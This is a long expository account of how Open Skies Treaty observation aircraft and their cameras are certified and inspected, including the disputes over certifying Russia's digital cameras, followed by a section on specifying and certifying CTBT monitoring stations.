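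The heights that the participants certified in 2002, as Dunay and colleagues list them, vary widely:

| Owner and aircraft | Hmin, vertical framing camera (metres) | Hmin, panoramic camera (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, OC-135 | 1,456 to 2,104 | 4,698 to 11,101 |
| Pod Group, C-130 | 1,210 to 1,950 | 3,810 to 5,050 |
| Russia, An-30 | 1,210 to 3,103 | None |
| Ukraine, An-30 | 1,073 to 2,993 | None |
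| Hungary, An-26 | 1,972 to 2,993 | None |
| Bulgaria, An-30 | 2,950 to 3,150 | 1,200 |
| United Kingdom, Andover | None | 854 |

The figures are ranges because each combination of lens, film and filter has its own Hmin. Sharper cameras have a higher Hmin. In its sharpest configuration, the American panoramic camera must be flown no lower than 11,101 metres, and at that height it covers a strip of ground about 23 kilometres wide.

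The camera is useless from that height on a cloudy day, and the trial flights had shown that crews often needed to fly below the clouds. Some owners therefore deliberately reduce their cameras' resolution so that they can use them at lower heights. The Pod Group can do this by fitting its panoramic camera with a filter, which lowers Hmin to 786 metres and narrows the strip to 4.3 kilometres. The Germans had used similar filters at Köln-Wahn.

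Under the taxi option, the host supplies the aircraft and benefits if the camera really is poor, so the same measurement then serves to prove that the camera is good enough. OSCC Decision Number Four requires such an aircraft to have a panoramic camera with an Hmin of at least 8,000 metres and three framing cameras that achieve a ground resolution of 30 centimetres from heights between 1,000 and 2,600 metres. Of the panoramic cameras certified in 2002, only the American one met the panoramic standard. The requirement did not apply until 2006, and the observing and observed parties may agree to waive it for a flight.

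### Who can block an aircraft

At the end of the week, the participants write a joint report that records the Hmin of each camera and confirms that the sensors and their covers meet the treaty's requirements. If they can't agree on its contents, nobody may use the aircraft for observation flights until they resolve the issue. Any state that sends participants can therefore block an aircraft by itself. Annex D does not require the objecting state to give technical reasons and sets no deadline for resolving the dispute. The power to block an aircraft became important when owners began to present digital cameras.

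States that do not attend have no right to reject the report. If no other state attends, the owner carries out the test flight and writes the report alone, and the others must accept it. This rule gives states a good reason to attend and prevents a government that took no part in the measurements from objecting years later.

Only one aircraft of each type and model has to be certified, provided that the others carry an identical set of sensors. In 2002 the United States had two OC-135s and Russia three An-30s, and for the Pod Group a single C-130 represented those of all its members. The particular aircraft that lands on a host's territory may therefore never have been tested, so the inspection before each flight has to establish that it matches the one in the certification report. To add or replace a sensor later, the owner must give 90 days' notice and have the new sensor certified.

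### Inspection before take-off

When the aircraft arrives, both sides first check that the covers over the sensors are still in place. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry, the covers either carry external seals or can be removed and fitted only on the ground. If the aircraft lands in a third member state on the way, officials there inspect the covers too.

The host may then search the aircraft for up to eight hours with a team of up to ten inspectors. They compare the sensors, lenses and film with those in the certification report and look for any equipment that the treaty does not allow. Annex F gives them stronger tools than visitors can demand at a certification:

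- a video probe for looking into cavities;
- X-ray equipment, including a type that works from one side by picking up scattered rays;
- ultrasonic imaging equipment;
- an analyser that records the signals in digital circuits;
- passive infrared sensors, which pick up heat;
- a 35-millimetre camera.

The OSCC later added a meter for voltage and resistance.

If the host's inspectors find something wrong, the visiting state has to show that the aircraft complies. If it can't, the host may prohibit the flight, but it must send all members a written explanation within seven days. The visitors may also cancel the flight and go home if the host's inspectors can't prove that they have removed all their tools. A flight prohibited or cancelled for these reasons doesn't count against anyone's quota.

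The search is much less extensive if the host supplies the aircraft. The inspecting state may then send at most five inspectors, who have access to the sensors and their related equipment but no right to X-ray the rest of the plane. The inspecting state has little to fear from hidden equipment on an aircraft the host controls, but it needs to know that the cameras work. If it finds a fault, it may accept other sensors, wait for a repair, fly anyway or cancel.

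Either side can also ask for a demonstration flight of up to two hours over the host's calibration target. This is the best protection against a camera that has improved since doing badly in certification, because the inspectors measure its performance again instead of comparing it with photographs. A host that isn't satisfied may propose a different minimum height for a camera, ban a radar, or prohibit the whole flight and take the matter to the OSCC. Under OSCC Decision Number One, the side that asked for the demonstration pays for the fuel, unless the result leads to the cancellation of the observation flight, in which case the other side pays. This gives states some reason not to ask without grounds.

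### From Hmin to a flight altitude

Hmin is a height above the ground, but pilots measure altitude by air pressure. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994) contains the method for converting Hmin into a flight altitude. For each straight leg of the route, the planners add Hmin to the elevation of the highest point directly below. If that point is 400 metres above sea level and Hmin is 1,450 metres, the aircraft must fly at 1,850 metres or higher.

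The planners then correct for temperature, because an altimeter reads too low in warm air. They multiply the altitude by the difference from the standard temperature and divide by 288. On a day 10 degrees warmer than standard, the correction is 64 metres, so the pilot flies at an indicated 1,786 metres. They also correct for air pressure where necessary.

National air traffic rules may require aircraft to use certain fixed altitudes. The crew may choose the nearest one, even if it is below Hmin, as long as the difference is no more than 150 metres at these heights. With an Hmin of 1,450 metres, flying 150 metres lower would improve the ground resolution from 30 to about 27 centimetres, which is within the 5-centimetre deviation the decision allows in either direction.

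The method generally favours the host, because the camera is further than it needs to be from any ground lower than the highest point of the leg, and its pictures of that ground are coarser than 30 centimetres. However, the calculation ignores high ground to the side of the route, which may be closer to a camera that looks sideways. In such cases, the host may ask for changes to the mission plan.

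### On board and in the darkroom

During the flight, the host normally has two monitors and an interpreter on the visitors' aircraft, plus one monitor for each sensor control station. For flights of up to 1,500 kilometres on a small aircraft, the visitors need accept only the two monitors and the interpreter. The monitors may walk around the aircraft, enter the cockpit, listen to the radio traffic and write down what the sensors are doing, but they may not interfere with the crew. If bad weather forces the aircraft below a camera's Hmin, the host may forbid the crew to use that camera until the aircraft climbs back above that height. When the host supplies the aircraft, the visitors' representatives may direct the sensors and, if they have announced it beforehand, operate them themselves.

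After landing, the main concern is the film, because careless or dishonest developing can ruin a good picture. The treaty therefore sets detailed rules for processing it. The inspecting state decides which side will process the film. A laboratory chosen by the host has three days from the aircraft's arrival at the point of exit, and one chosen by the inspecting state has ten days from the aircraft's departure.

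When one side develops the film, the other may send two officials to watch every step, from unsealing the container to making copies. Under Annex K, they may bring thermometers, stopwatches, litmus paper and instruments for testing the chemicals and measuring the darkness of the film. Before developing the film, the laboratory must run a test strip with 21 steps of grey through the same machine. If the strip doesn't match the specifications the states exchanged earlier, the laboratory must correct the process first, unless both sides agree to go ahead.

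Any member may also request unexposed film and developing chemicals from another member, which has 30 days to send them, and test them at home. This lets a suspicious government examine the film for as long as it likes, with its own equipment and without the supplier watching. The treaty has no comparable provision for cameras.

If the pictures are poor and the two sides can't agree whether the camera, its operators or the laboratory was to blame, OSCC Decision Number Five holds the inspecting state responsible, and the flight counts against the quotas. A host that supplies the aircraft could therefore benefit from secretly spoiling the pictures. The inspecting state's best protection is to request a demonstration flight beforehand.

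### When a state suspects a certified sensor

If a state that has used or received an aircraft suspects that one of the aircraft's sensors no longer matches the certified one, it notifies all members under paragraph 13 of Article IV. The owner must then make the sensor match again, for example by repairing or replacing it. If an interested state asks, the owner must also prove the match in a demonstration flight the next time it uses the aircraft. Any other state that has expressed concern may send people to take part.

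If doubts remain after that, states can refer the issue to the OSCC under paragraph 14. Because the OSCC acts by consensus, the owner can block any finding against itself. Article IV also doesn't ground the aircraft while the members argue. A worried host has to rely on its rights before each flight, when it can prohibit the mission without anyone's consent. The procedure therefore works well for worn-out lenses and honest mistakes, which an owner has no reason to deny, but puts much less pressure on an owner that is cheating.

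### What the inspectors could miss

All these checks must leave the aircraft in working order. The inspectors may not alter its electrical or mechanical structure, so they can't take sealed units apart. An X-ray shows the shape and density of components but not what a chip does. A hidden device that is switched off gives off no heat and sends no signals for the analyser to record.

Covert recording equipment could also be hidden in the radios, antennas and navigation receivers that every aircraft needs. A receiver that also recorded military transmissions could look normal. Inspectors can check the cameras against the photographs and descriptions in the certification report, but Annex D requires no similar record of the other electronics. For those, inspectors depend on their own notes from earlier visits and their knowledge of the aircraft type. Ten inspectors also can't examine every part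 of a large jet in eight hours.

The treaty's tests are much better at detecting an excessively sharp camera than a hidden sensor. Inspectors can measure sharpness by flying over the stripes and examining the negative, without knowing how the camera works inside, but no test flight can show that an aircraft carries no other sensors. Film made the cameras fairly easy to trust because the negative is the only record, its frames are numbered, and the host is entitled to a complete copy. To keep extra pictures, the visitors would need a second camera or a secret roll of film, and both are bulky enough for a search to find.

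The host's surest defence against hidden electronics was still the taxi option, but after the treaty entered into force Russia insisted on it less than others had expected. In July 2002 it announced that it would not normally provide aircraft for flights starting from Ulan-Ude in Siberia, and in 2002 and 2003 it let France, the United Kingdom and the United States each make a flight from near Moscow without a Russian plane. Dunay and colleagues attribute the Siberian decision to financial, logistical and technical considerations, and Russia's only certified aircraft at the time, the An-30, had a limited range. Saving money may have mattered more than trust in the inspections. Still, Russia was now willing to let foreign aircraft fly over its territory after an eight-hour search, which the Soviet delegation in Ottawa had considered inadequate.

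## The move from film to digital cameras and the disputes over certifying them

Members of the Open Skies Treaty had to give up film because manufacturers were phasing it out. By June 2010, Kodak had stopped making two of its three film types for treaty flights, according to the OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010), a speech by Scott Simmons, the American chairman of the OSCC's working group on sensors.

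Joint certification had settled how much detail a film camera could record, but the move to digital cameras reopened the question. Once a laboratory has developed a negative, nobody can add detail to it, so the analysts' reading of the stripes is final. A digital image passes through software in the camera, and its owner can process it again at home. If that made the picture sharper, the Hmin agreed at certification would be too low. Orych (2015), in *Entering the digital era of the Open Skies Treaty*, writes that the working group spent over seven years making sure that no known technique could do this.

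### Pixels, blur and sharpening

Each pixel records the average brightness of one patch of ground. Dunay and colleagues distinguish the size of that patch from the treaty's ground resolution, which analysts read from the striped target. If the bars are half as wide as the patch, every pixel covers equal amounts of black and white, and the whole target appears grey. If the bars are as wide as the patch, the contrast depends on how the pixels happen to line up with them. The bars show at full contrast when each pixel covers exactly one bar, and vanish when each pixel covers half of a black bar and half of a white one.

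For pixels that each cover 30 centimetres of ground, Dunay and colleagues give these best cases, which assume a perfect lens, clear air and no electronic noise:

| Width of the bars | Contrast left in the image | Can an analyst tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|
| 42 cm | 81% | Reliably |
| 30 cm | 64% | Probably |
| 21 cm | 37% | Possibly |
| 15 cm | 0% | No |

No software can improve on these figures. They also show that a cap on pixel size wouldn't have enforced the treaty's limit, because a camera with 30-centimetre pixels may reveal 21-centimetre bars. The OSCC kept the striped targets and the human analysts for digital cameras.

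An image can be sharpened when its blur is wider than a pixel. Blur spreads the light from each point over neighbouring pixels, and someone who knows the exact pattern of the spread can calculate what the sharper image looked like. Dunay and colleagues tested this on an aerial picture of an airliner that they had blurred by computer. Without noise, they restored the picture completely. With 1 per cent of noise, too little for the eye to notice, the simple calculation failed. Wiener filtering, a more sophisticated method, restored only part of the detail, including the plane's four engines, which had been indistinguishable in the blurred version.

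An owner who wanted a low Hmin could therefore present a camera with a blur that it knew how to remove. The calibration target offers a defence, because everyone knows exactly what it looks like. A computer can simulate pictures of the target with different pixel sizes and amounts of blur until one matches the real picture. Dunay and colleagues did this with an image taken by a digital video camera at 900 metres. The finest bars visible by eye were 17.7 centimetres wide. The best match had a pixel size of 17.3 centimetres and a blur no wider than one pixel, so sharpening could not have revealed more detail. They recommend the method only as a supplement to reading the bars by eye, since the older test's simplicity may be what makes it credible.

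The same problem affects owners who deliberately degrade their cameras to fly lower. Software can remove a blur that is uniform across the picture. A digital system therefore has to merge its pixels into fewer, larger ones, and an optical filter has to blur different parts of the picture differently or add noise. Russia asked for extensive laboratory tests of the filters on Germany's camera, and the tests confirmed that the filters' effect was irreversible.

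### The rules of 2010

Members revived the sensor working group in February 2005, after it had been inactive for more than seven years. The group tested procedures before writing them into decisions. In 2008 it questioned seven camera manufacturers, and that December the United States gave every delegation a set of digital images from test flights over a target in Ohio.

In May 2010, the OSCC adopted the main decision, a revision of Decision 14, which had covered video cameras. The narrow video category thus opened the way to better electronic cameras, as Western negotiators had hoped. The decision allows cameras that record in black and white, red, green, blue and near-infrared, a band just beyond visible red. Simmons (2010) explained in *Transition to the Digital Future* that the specifications generally matched cameras already on the market so that members could buy them off the shelf.

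The experts excluded optical line scanners, a popular design that builds up a picture strip by strip as the aircraft moves forward. Some models have two rows of detectors offset by half a pixel, and combining the rows nearly doubles the resolution. According to Orych, the working group found no physical way of disabling this feature that others could verify, so it first rejected these models. It later rejected all optical line scanners because their pictures need so much processing that the processing is hard to control.

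Other designs passed after testing. Some cameras join several small pictures into a large one, and the experts worried that the overlaps might be sharper than the rest of the image. Polish specialists compared more than 2,000 Hmin results from almost 110 observers and found no difference between the two. American specialists examined cameras that calculate part of the colour at each pixel from its neighbours, and concluded that the choice of calculation hardly affected resolution.

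After a flight, the crew may keep only files in a common format, which contain the images and details of the flight, and must erase everything else. This rule is harder to check than the others because a copy of a digital file, unlike a secret roll of film, fits on a memory chip, and watching someone wipe one disk doesn't prove that no copy exists elsewhere.

### The An-30B, 2013 to 2014

Russia, which had once resisted electro-optical sensors, was the first to present a digital camera, the OSDCAM4060. The Russian company PO KSI built it specially for the treaty, with 40 lenses and 60 detector arrays. The camera has four configurations, and metal covers block the lenses that a configuration doesn't need.

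Fifty-eight experts from 22 states attended the certification from 21 to 27 September 2013. They inspected the camera and its An-30B aircraft, took part in demonstration flights, checked how the Russians produced the final files and worked out an Hmin for each configuration. Orych calls the event "slightly problematic" but ultimately a success. In November, Sergei Ryzhkov, head of the Russian centre that carries out arms control agreements, told Interfax that the equipment had passed.

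The United States did not give its approval until the following June. In the meantime, Russia annexed Crimea. Mike Rogers, chairman of the House intelligence committee, wrote to President Obama about "the technical advantages Russia would gain". The Washington Times (2014) reported that four senators from both parties urged the secretary of state to consider carefully what certification would mean for future flights.

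Krepon (2014), a longtime American advocate of the treaty, called the affair a "tempest in a teapot". The US director of national intelligence had already agreed to let companies sell satellite pictures with better resolution than the treaty allows. Krepon also pointed out that Russia had a digital camera ready while the Pentagon hadn't yet asked companies to bid for one. The Russian Foreign Ministry called the American attitude "highly non-constructive".

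On 2 June a State Department source announced that the United States had certified the camera, so all 34 members had now certified it. The Pentagon had opposed certification, according to TASS's *US certifies Russia's new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights*. If it had technical grounds, they are not public. Russia made its first digital treaty flight in July 2014, over Poland. At a hearing in February 2015, Representative Mike Rogers of Alabama asked whether the US European Command had objected to Russian requests under the treaty the year before. Brian McKeon of the Defense Department replied that other parts of US policy would ease the command's "specific concerns". A classified letter described both the concerns and the remedy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia's Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA "Concern"* (2015).

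### The Tu-154M, 2016

Russia used the An-30B over Europe, but the Tu-154M jet had enough range for flights over the United States, and objections grew after Russia submitted technical data for a digital camera on that jet in February 2016. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee that digital techniques gave Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on American infrastructure, bases and ports. Admiral Cecil Haney, head of Strategic Command, wrote to Congress that the treaty had become "a critical component of Russia's intelligence collection capability", although a year earlier he had testified that the flights did not significantly affect his command. The Washington Free Beacon reported that three Republican committee chairmen asked Obama to reject the camera, citing Russia's failure to comply with other parts of the treaty.

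The most precise technical objection came from General Robin Rand of the Air Force, who wrote that Russia could keep the raw data from a flight and later use advanced processing to sharpen the pictures beyond the treaty's limit. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the Navy's strategic missile programmes, replied to the same question from Congress that he saw no significant concern, because commercial satellites took similar pictures and the flights added little to Russia's other sources. The Federation of American Scientists published the two replies side by side.

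Rand's scenario requires Russia to break the rule on erasure, and other states would struggle to detect a breach. It also requires the raw data to contain detail missing from the certified pictures, which can be checked with the calibration target. If the blur is no wider than a pixel, future software could recover little additional detail.

State Department and Joint Chiefs of Staff officials said the camera was within the treaty's scope and added no capabilities, according to Brookings' *The case for open skies*. That is fair on sharpness, but a digital camera collects more than the treaty's black-and-white film. It records colour and near-infrared, and Rand noted that the Russian system could take many more pictures per flight. However, members had agreed to the extra bands in 2010, so this was an argument against the rules rather than the Russian camera.

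Later in 2016, experts from 22 states confirmed that the system complied. According to DefenseMirror, Ryzhkov said Russia had carried out about 300 flight and ground tests over three years.

### The Tu-214ON, 2018

The third certification should have been the easiest, because the new Tu-214ON carried the digital camera that members had already approved for the Tu-154M, and Russia had dropped plans to fit a radar. Officials examined the aircraft in two stages at Kubinka, near Moscow. In May 2018, foreign inspectors joined four demonstration flights over the calibration target and reviewed the aircraft's design, camera and ground processing equipment, Shephard Media reported. Seventy-two experts from 23 states attended the final stage, from 2 to 11 September.

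On the last day, every head of delegation except the American signed the document. Ryzhkov accused the United States of breaching the treaty by refusing without explanation, on direct instructions from Washington. Annex D does not require reasons for a refusal, so the charge of a breach is weak, but his complaint about the missing explanation is stronger because the Americans could have raised any technical doubts since May.

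A week later Andrea Thompson, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. She didn't say what about, or why it had not consulted them sooner. The United States told other members almost immediately that it would sign, and signed in Vienna on 24 September. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that a State Department official then said the review had shown that the aircraft and sensor met all the treaty's requirements. *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (Spitzer, 2018) notes that the reasons for the delay never became public.

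America's European allies had the most to lose if a Russian camera was too sharp, since most Russian flights went over their territory. Their delegations still signed, and several of these countries were planning digital cameras of their own, so they also had an interest in setting a precedent that digital cameras could pass certification.

### The objections and the ageing American fleet

Rand's argument was about equipment, while most of the others were about the flights themselves. Stewart and Haney worried that Russia was photographing American infrastructure, which it had been entitled to do with film since 2002. The letters from Congress also cited Russia's conduct in Ukraine and its restrictions on flights over its own territory. In 2018 the United States offered no objection to the camera. Certification most likely attracted these complaints because it was one of the few points at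 which a single government could stop something.

The condition of the American fleet added to the resentment. Its two OC-135Bs dated from the 1960s. They carried four film cameras, and a long mission could require 12,000 metres of film and seven refrigerated cabinets to store it, according to *Visibility as a Virtue*, an article by Teledyne Imaging, a camera maker involved in the switch to digital. The Air Force awarded a $36.6 million contract for digital cameras in early 2016, while its officers were warning Congress about Russia's digital cameras.

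Congress then barred the release of the money unless the defence secretary confirmed that the new cameras would take better pictures than the Pentagon could buy commercially, and the president or secretary of state confirmed that the United States had penalised Russia for its violations. The first condition was hard to meet because the cameras were legally limited to a resolution of 30 centimetres, which Spitzer describes as equal to the best commercial satellites. The Arms Control Association reported that the Trump administration had objected to an earlier House version that would have blocked the funds, saying it would prevent the country from "keeping pace with Russian Open Skies aircraft sensor upgrades".

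The aircraft themselves were breaking down, and crews had to end several missions early. In 2018 the administration requested $222 million for two new ones. The first digital system was ready for operational testing in May 2020, but President Trump announced that month that the United States would leave the treaty, and the Air Force put the programme on hold. In 2021 it sent both OC-135Bs to Arizona for storage.

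### Why the United States and Russia left

The main American complaints concerned access to Russian territory. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed exclave between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It also closed a 10-kilometre strip along its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The treaty allows this along borders with non-members. Russia recognises the two regions as independent states, but the other members regard them as part of Georgia, which is a member. From January 2018 the United States restricted Russian flights in response. By September, Thompson said, Russia had resolved one violation and hinted that it might resolve another, but it would not change its position on Kaliningrad.

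The dispute over Georgia also stopped other countries' flights. Georgia refused to accept Russian flights and would not join the consensus on quotas for 2018, so no country flew a regular treaty mission that year. Flights could resume in 2019 only because Russia stopped requesting one over Georgia. An unrelated dispute between Greece and Turkey over whether to put Cyprus's application on the agenda had kept the OSCC from making any decisions between January 2011 and July 2012.

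The State Department's 2015 compliance report contained one complaint about Russian flights over the United States, which was that Russia was not supplying film copies made directly from the original negatives. Digital cameras would have solved this problem, since a copy of a digital file is identical to the original.

In March 2020 three Republican senators urged Trump to withdraw from the treaty, citing the cost of replacing the aircraft, the small benefit to the United States and Russian violations. Two senior Democrats had written in February that leaving would make the country and its allies less safe. The next administration did not reverse the withdrawal. In March 2021 the State Department told allies that rejoining a treaty "that Russia continues to violate" would send the wrong message, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

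Russia also withdrew for reasons unrelated to equipment. After the United States announced its departure, Russia demanded written guarantees that the remaining members would not pass on pictures of Russia to the Americans and would allow flights over US bases on their territory. On 22 December 2020 it gave them until the new year to accept in legally binding form. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum on 30 December but offered to keep talking in the OSCC. Russia began its withdrawal procedures in January 2021 and said it might reconsider if the United States returned. In late May the Americans told Russia they would not rejoin, and Russia gave formal notice of withdrawal on 18 June.

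The treaty's inspections could not have met the Russian demand, because a seal or a test flight can show what a camera recorded but can't control what an ally does with its copy of the images.

### The remaining members

The departures removed many members' main reason to fly. Almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members do not fly over one another. More than half of Canada's missions had been over those two countries. At the end of 2021 the 32 remaining members still hadn't agreed on quotas for 2022. Belarus, which had relied on Russian aircraft, was not going to make or receive any flights that year.

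According to Graef, eight members had certified aircraft at that point: Bulgaria, Canada, France, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, Turkey and Ukraine. Bulgaria had stopped flying, and Canada and France shared a single container of cameras. Sweden had decided to stop leasing out its aircraft in 2022, which left fewer options for members that had no aircraft of their own.

Germany and Romania were still working to certify new aircraft, which Graef expected to become available in late 2022. The German aircraft, an Airbus A319, was to be the first to carry a thermal infrared camera as well as digital ones. Almost thirty years after the treaty's signing, members were still using only optical and video cameras. In July 2021, before its certification, the A319 made a flight outside the treaty to photograph flood damage in western Germany for relief workers.

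In April 2021 the Russian state company Rostec announced a refit of Russia's two Tu-214ONs for another use and listed possible new equipment, Janes reported. The War Zone said that the air force, if it kept the aircraft, would probably put back the sharper camera that Russia had removed to satisfy the treaty.

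## How CTBT monitoring stations are specified, built and certified

Seismologists spent twenty years trying out a shared network for monitoring a nuclear test ban before diplomats finished the treaty. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal for a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could jointly detect and identify nuclear explosions. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War and concentrated on seismology, because a secret explosion is hardest to detect underground, where it is also hard to tell from an earthquake.

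The group's first report, in 1978, proposed that more than fifty seismological observatories send readings to international data centres. Level I readings were a few figures for each signal, such as its arrival time, frequency and strength. Level II was mainly the waveform, the recording of the ground's movement, which observatories would send only on request. A government that has the waveform can make its own measurements instead of trusting someone else's, but only if it knows how the seismometer responds to movement. Exchanging waveforms therefore made common technical standards more important.

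### Three trials and a joint experiment

*NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes the group's trials. All three worked at NORSAR, Norway's institute for detecting nuclear tests by seismology, and Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary throughout.

The first trial lasted two months in the autumn of 1984. Seventy-five stations in 37 countries sent Level I data over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunication network, and centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them. The participants concluded that equipment and standardisation needed more work. The Soviet Union had been wary of going further, but in July 1986, the year after Gorbachev came to power, its ambassador suggested making much more use of digital waveforms.

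In the spring of 1991, 60 stations in 34 countries exchanged waveforms as well. Four centres analysed the data and took turns merging their lists of events, which convinced the group that a real system should have only one centre.

The last trial began in January 1995, during the CTBT negotiations. It tested the design that the treaty adopted, with primary stations that transmit continuously, auxiliary stations that supply data on request, and a single data centre. The United States paid an estimated $30 million a year for the centre, in Arlington, and other countries contributed stations at their own expense. When the centre closed in March 2000, 60 countries were taking part, and the United States gave its software to the CTBT secretariat in Vienna.

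The United States and the Soviet Union had meanwhile tried something closer to the Open Skies approach, in which the inspecting state brings its own instruments. In 1974 they had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Some Americans suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding this limit because its explosions in Kazakhstan produced strong seismic waves. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country exploded a nuclear device at its own test site and let the other measure it there. The Americans used equipment called CORRTEX to work out the yield from the shock wave close to the explosion rather than from seismic waves far away.

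The two explosions, on 17 August in Nevada and 14 September near Semipalatinsk, had similar yields. But NORESS, a group of seismometers in Norway, recorded a magnitude of 5.1 for the American explosion and 6.9 for the Soviet one, whose waves were about sixty times as large. The magnitudes differed because the rock beneath the Nevada site absorbs far more of the energy. Ringdal and colleagues report that the argument over yields then ended, though they give much of the credit to a calculation NORSAR had published the year before, based on a different type of seismic wave.

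The experiment showed that governments can misinterpret accurate readings if they don't know how the ground affects the waves. They learned less about permanent equipment, because each team brought its instruments for a single explosion that the host had announced. A network meant to detect secret tests must run all the time, and under the CTBT the host countries run the stations.

### Ownership, money and data

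Under Article IV of the treaty, the state that hosts a station, or otherwise takes responsibility for it, owns and operates it. Australia, for example, is responsible for a seismic station at Mawson in Antarctica. The technical secretariat has authority over the network and supervises its operation. A local institution, such as a university or a geological survey, usually does the daily work. According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025), contracts with the operators cover 170 certified stations and xenon-measuring systems.

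The organisation uses its members' contributions to build and run most types of station. For auxiliary seismic stations, the hosts pay for operation, maintenance and physical security, while the organisation pays only for data transmission and the equipment that signs the data. Many of these stations existed before the treaty as part of national networks, but developing countries without such a network have struggled to keep theirs working. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped with the cost. CTBTO reports that two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan came back into operation in 2025.

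Every member may receive all the data, and the host can also use its station's readings for its own purposes, such as studying earthquakes.

Host countries and the secretariat are supposed to sign agreements that exempt equipment from taxes and customs duties. Only 50 of the 89 hosts have signed one, and 42 of these agreements are in force. This matters because slow customs clearance can keep a broken station out of action. The secretariat made 350 deliveries of parts to 63 host countries in 2025.

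### What a station must achieve

Experts from 44 signatories, including the United States, Russia, China, Iran and Israel, met in Vienna in April 1997 to work on the network's technical requirements. CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) contains the results. The main figures for two types of station are:

| Requirement | Primary seismic station | Radionuclide station for particles |
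|---|---|---|
| What it records | Ground movement between 0.02 and 16 cycles per second | Radioactive particles from at least 500 cubic metres of air an hour |
| Sensitivity | Instrument noise at least 10 decibels below the quietest natural vibration at the site | 10 to 30 microbecquerels of barium-140 per cubic metre |
| Accuracy | Strength of movement within 5 per cent; clock within 10 milliseconds | Able to distinguish gamma rays of closely similar energies |
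| Delay before data reach Vienna | 5 minutes | 3 days |
| Data availability over a year | 98 per cent | 95 per cent, with no more than 7 days out of action in a row |

The ten-decibel requirement limits the seismometer's own noise to a tenth of the power of the natural vibration, so the instrument adds little to the background from which analysts have to pick out an explosion. The ten-millisecond limit is also strict, since a seismic wave near the surface travels less than 100 metres in that time.

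Barium-140 is one of the radioactive substances a nuclear explosion produces. The radionuclide station draws air through a filter for 24 hours, allows up to another day for short-lived natural radioactivity to fade, and then measures the gamma rays from the filter for at least 20 hours. At the stricter limit of 10 microbecquerels, a filter that caught all the barium in a day's air would produce about one radioactive decay every eight seconds.

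Most of the requirements concern performance and leave the design open. A seismometer may stand in a vault or a borehole, and a particle station may run automatically or rely on someone to change the filter every day. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, describe three automatic systems that the network accepts for detecting xenon, a gas that can leak from underground explosions. The French system identifies xenon by its gamma rays, while the Swedish and Russian systems detect a beta particle and a gamma ray that arrive together. All three must be able to detect one millibecquerel of xenon-133 per cubic metre of air.

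This flexibility suited a network that had to include existing stations. The experts wanted new stations to comply from the start but allowed old ones to be upgraded gradually as money became available. The flexibility also meant that a government did not have to accept a machine designed by a rival.

The experts set more requirements where stations had to work together. They specified common data formats and a minimum number of sensors for new seismic arrays (groups of seismometers whose signals analysts combine to detect weaker events). The secretariat has since developed standard software for collecting a station's data and sending them to Vienna, and in 2025 it was trying to reduce the number of versions in use. Rival states may therefore use different seismometers but process the readings with the same program, so a hidden fault in that program could affect many countries at once.

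### Buying the instruments

The secretariat generally holds an international tender to choose a contractor to design, manufacture and install a station, according to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. The secretariat also advises on construction and reviews the work. In 1997 the experts expected these contractors to include government bodies and scientific institutions as well as private firms.

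A few specialised companies make much of the equipment. CTBTO's *Technical Training for Stations Operators of IMS Infrasound Stations* describes an August 2026 course for infrasound operators that covered digitizers from the Canadian firm Nanometrics and the American brand Quanterra. A digitizer turns the sensor's electrical signal into numbers. In the network's early years, Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tested Canadian, French, British and American digitizers for it. The instruments, and the laboratories able to test them, thus came from fewer countries than took part in the network.

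The secretariat is working with manufacturers, measurement laboratories and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures to develop "type approval" for critical equipment. Testing a model once would avoid repeating the same work for each station, much as one Open Skies certification can cover several identical aircraft. Stations would still need their own checks, because type approval wouldn't show whether a particular unit had changed since leaving the factory.

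Manufacturers may help maintain equipment long after they sell it. In 2025, makers of radionuclide equipment carried out preventive maintenance at at least 14 stations, in countries including Brazil, Cameroon, Japan and the United States.

The network has also cost far more than its designers expected. In 1997 they estimated the remaining investment in the whole verification system at $130 million to $140 million. By 2025 members had provided $558 million for installing and upgrading stations alone, though this figure reflects inflation and includes the replacement of old equipment.

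### From an empty site to a certified station

The treaty lists the coordinates of every station, but only a survey can establish whether the ground is quiet enough and what the design must allow for. One station in the network, near Karasjok in northern Norway, began as a research project before the treaty existed. In 1986 Mykkeltveit and a colleague surveyed the area and found an excellent site for a seismic array. Sami herders moved their reindeer through the site, so NORSAR needed their consent, which it obtained by covering the seismometer vaults with turf and peat to make them inconspicuous. NORSAR built the array in 1987 with American funding.

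The secretariat certified primary seismic station PS28 on 8 November 2001, according to CTBTO's *Monitoring stations in Norway and Austria certified*. NORSAR later tried to add an infrasound station near Karasjok, but the detectors needed a fence, and about ten years of negotiations failed to secure approval. NORSAR eventually built the station at Bardufoss, also in northern Norway.

The operator has usually done most of the work by the time the secretariat visits a station to certify it. *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*, by Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, describes the American procedure as it stood in 2000. They worked at Sandia, which guided the operators of US stations through certification. The first station they describe as having passed was PS47, a seismic array at Mina, Nevada.

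The operator starts by collecting documents on the ownership of the land and equipment, maps and wiring diagrams, the power supply, physical security, software, spare parts, calibration schedules and the experience of the staff. Sandia checks them against the secretariat's requirements and asks the operator for anything missing.

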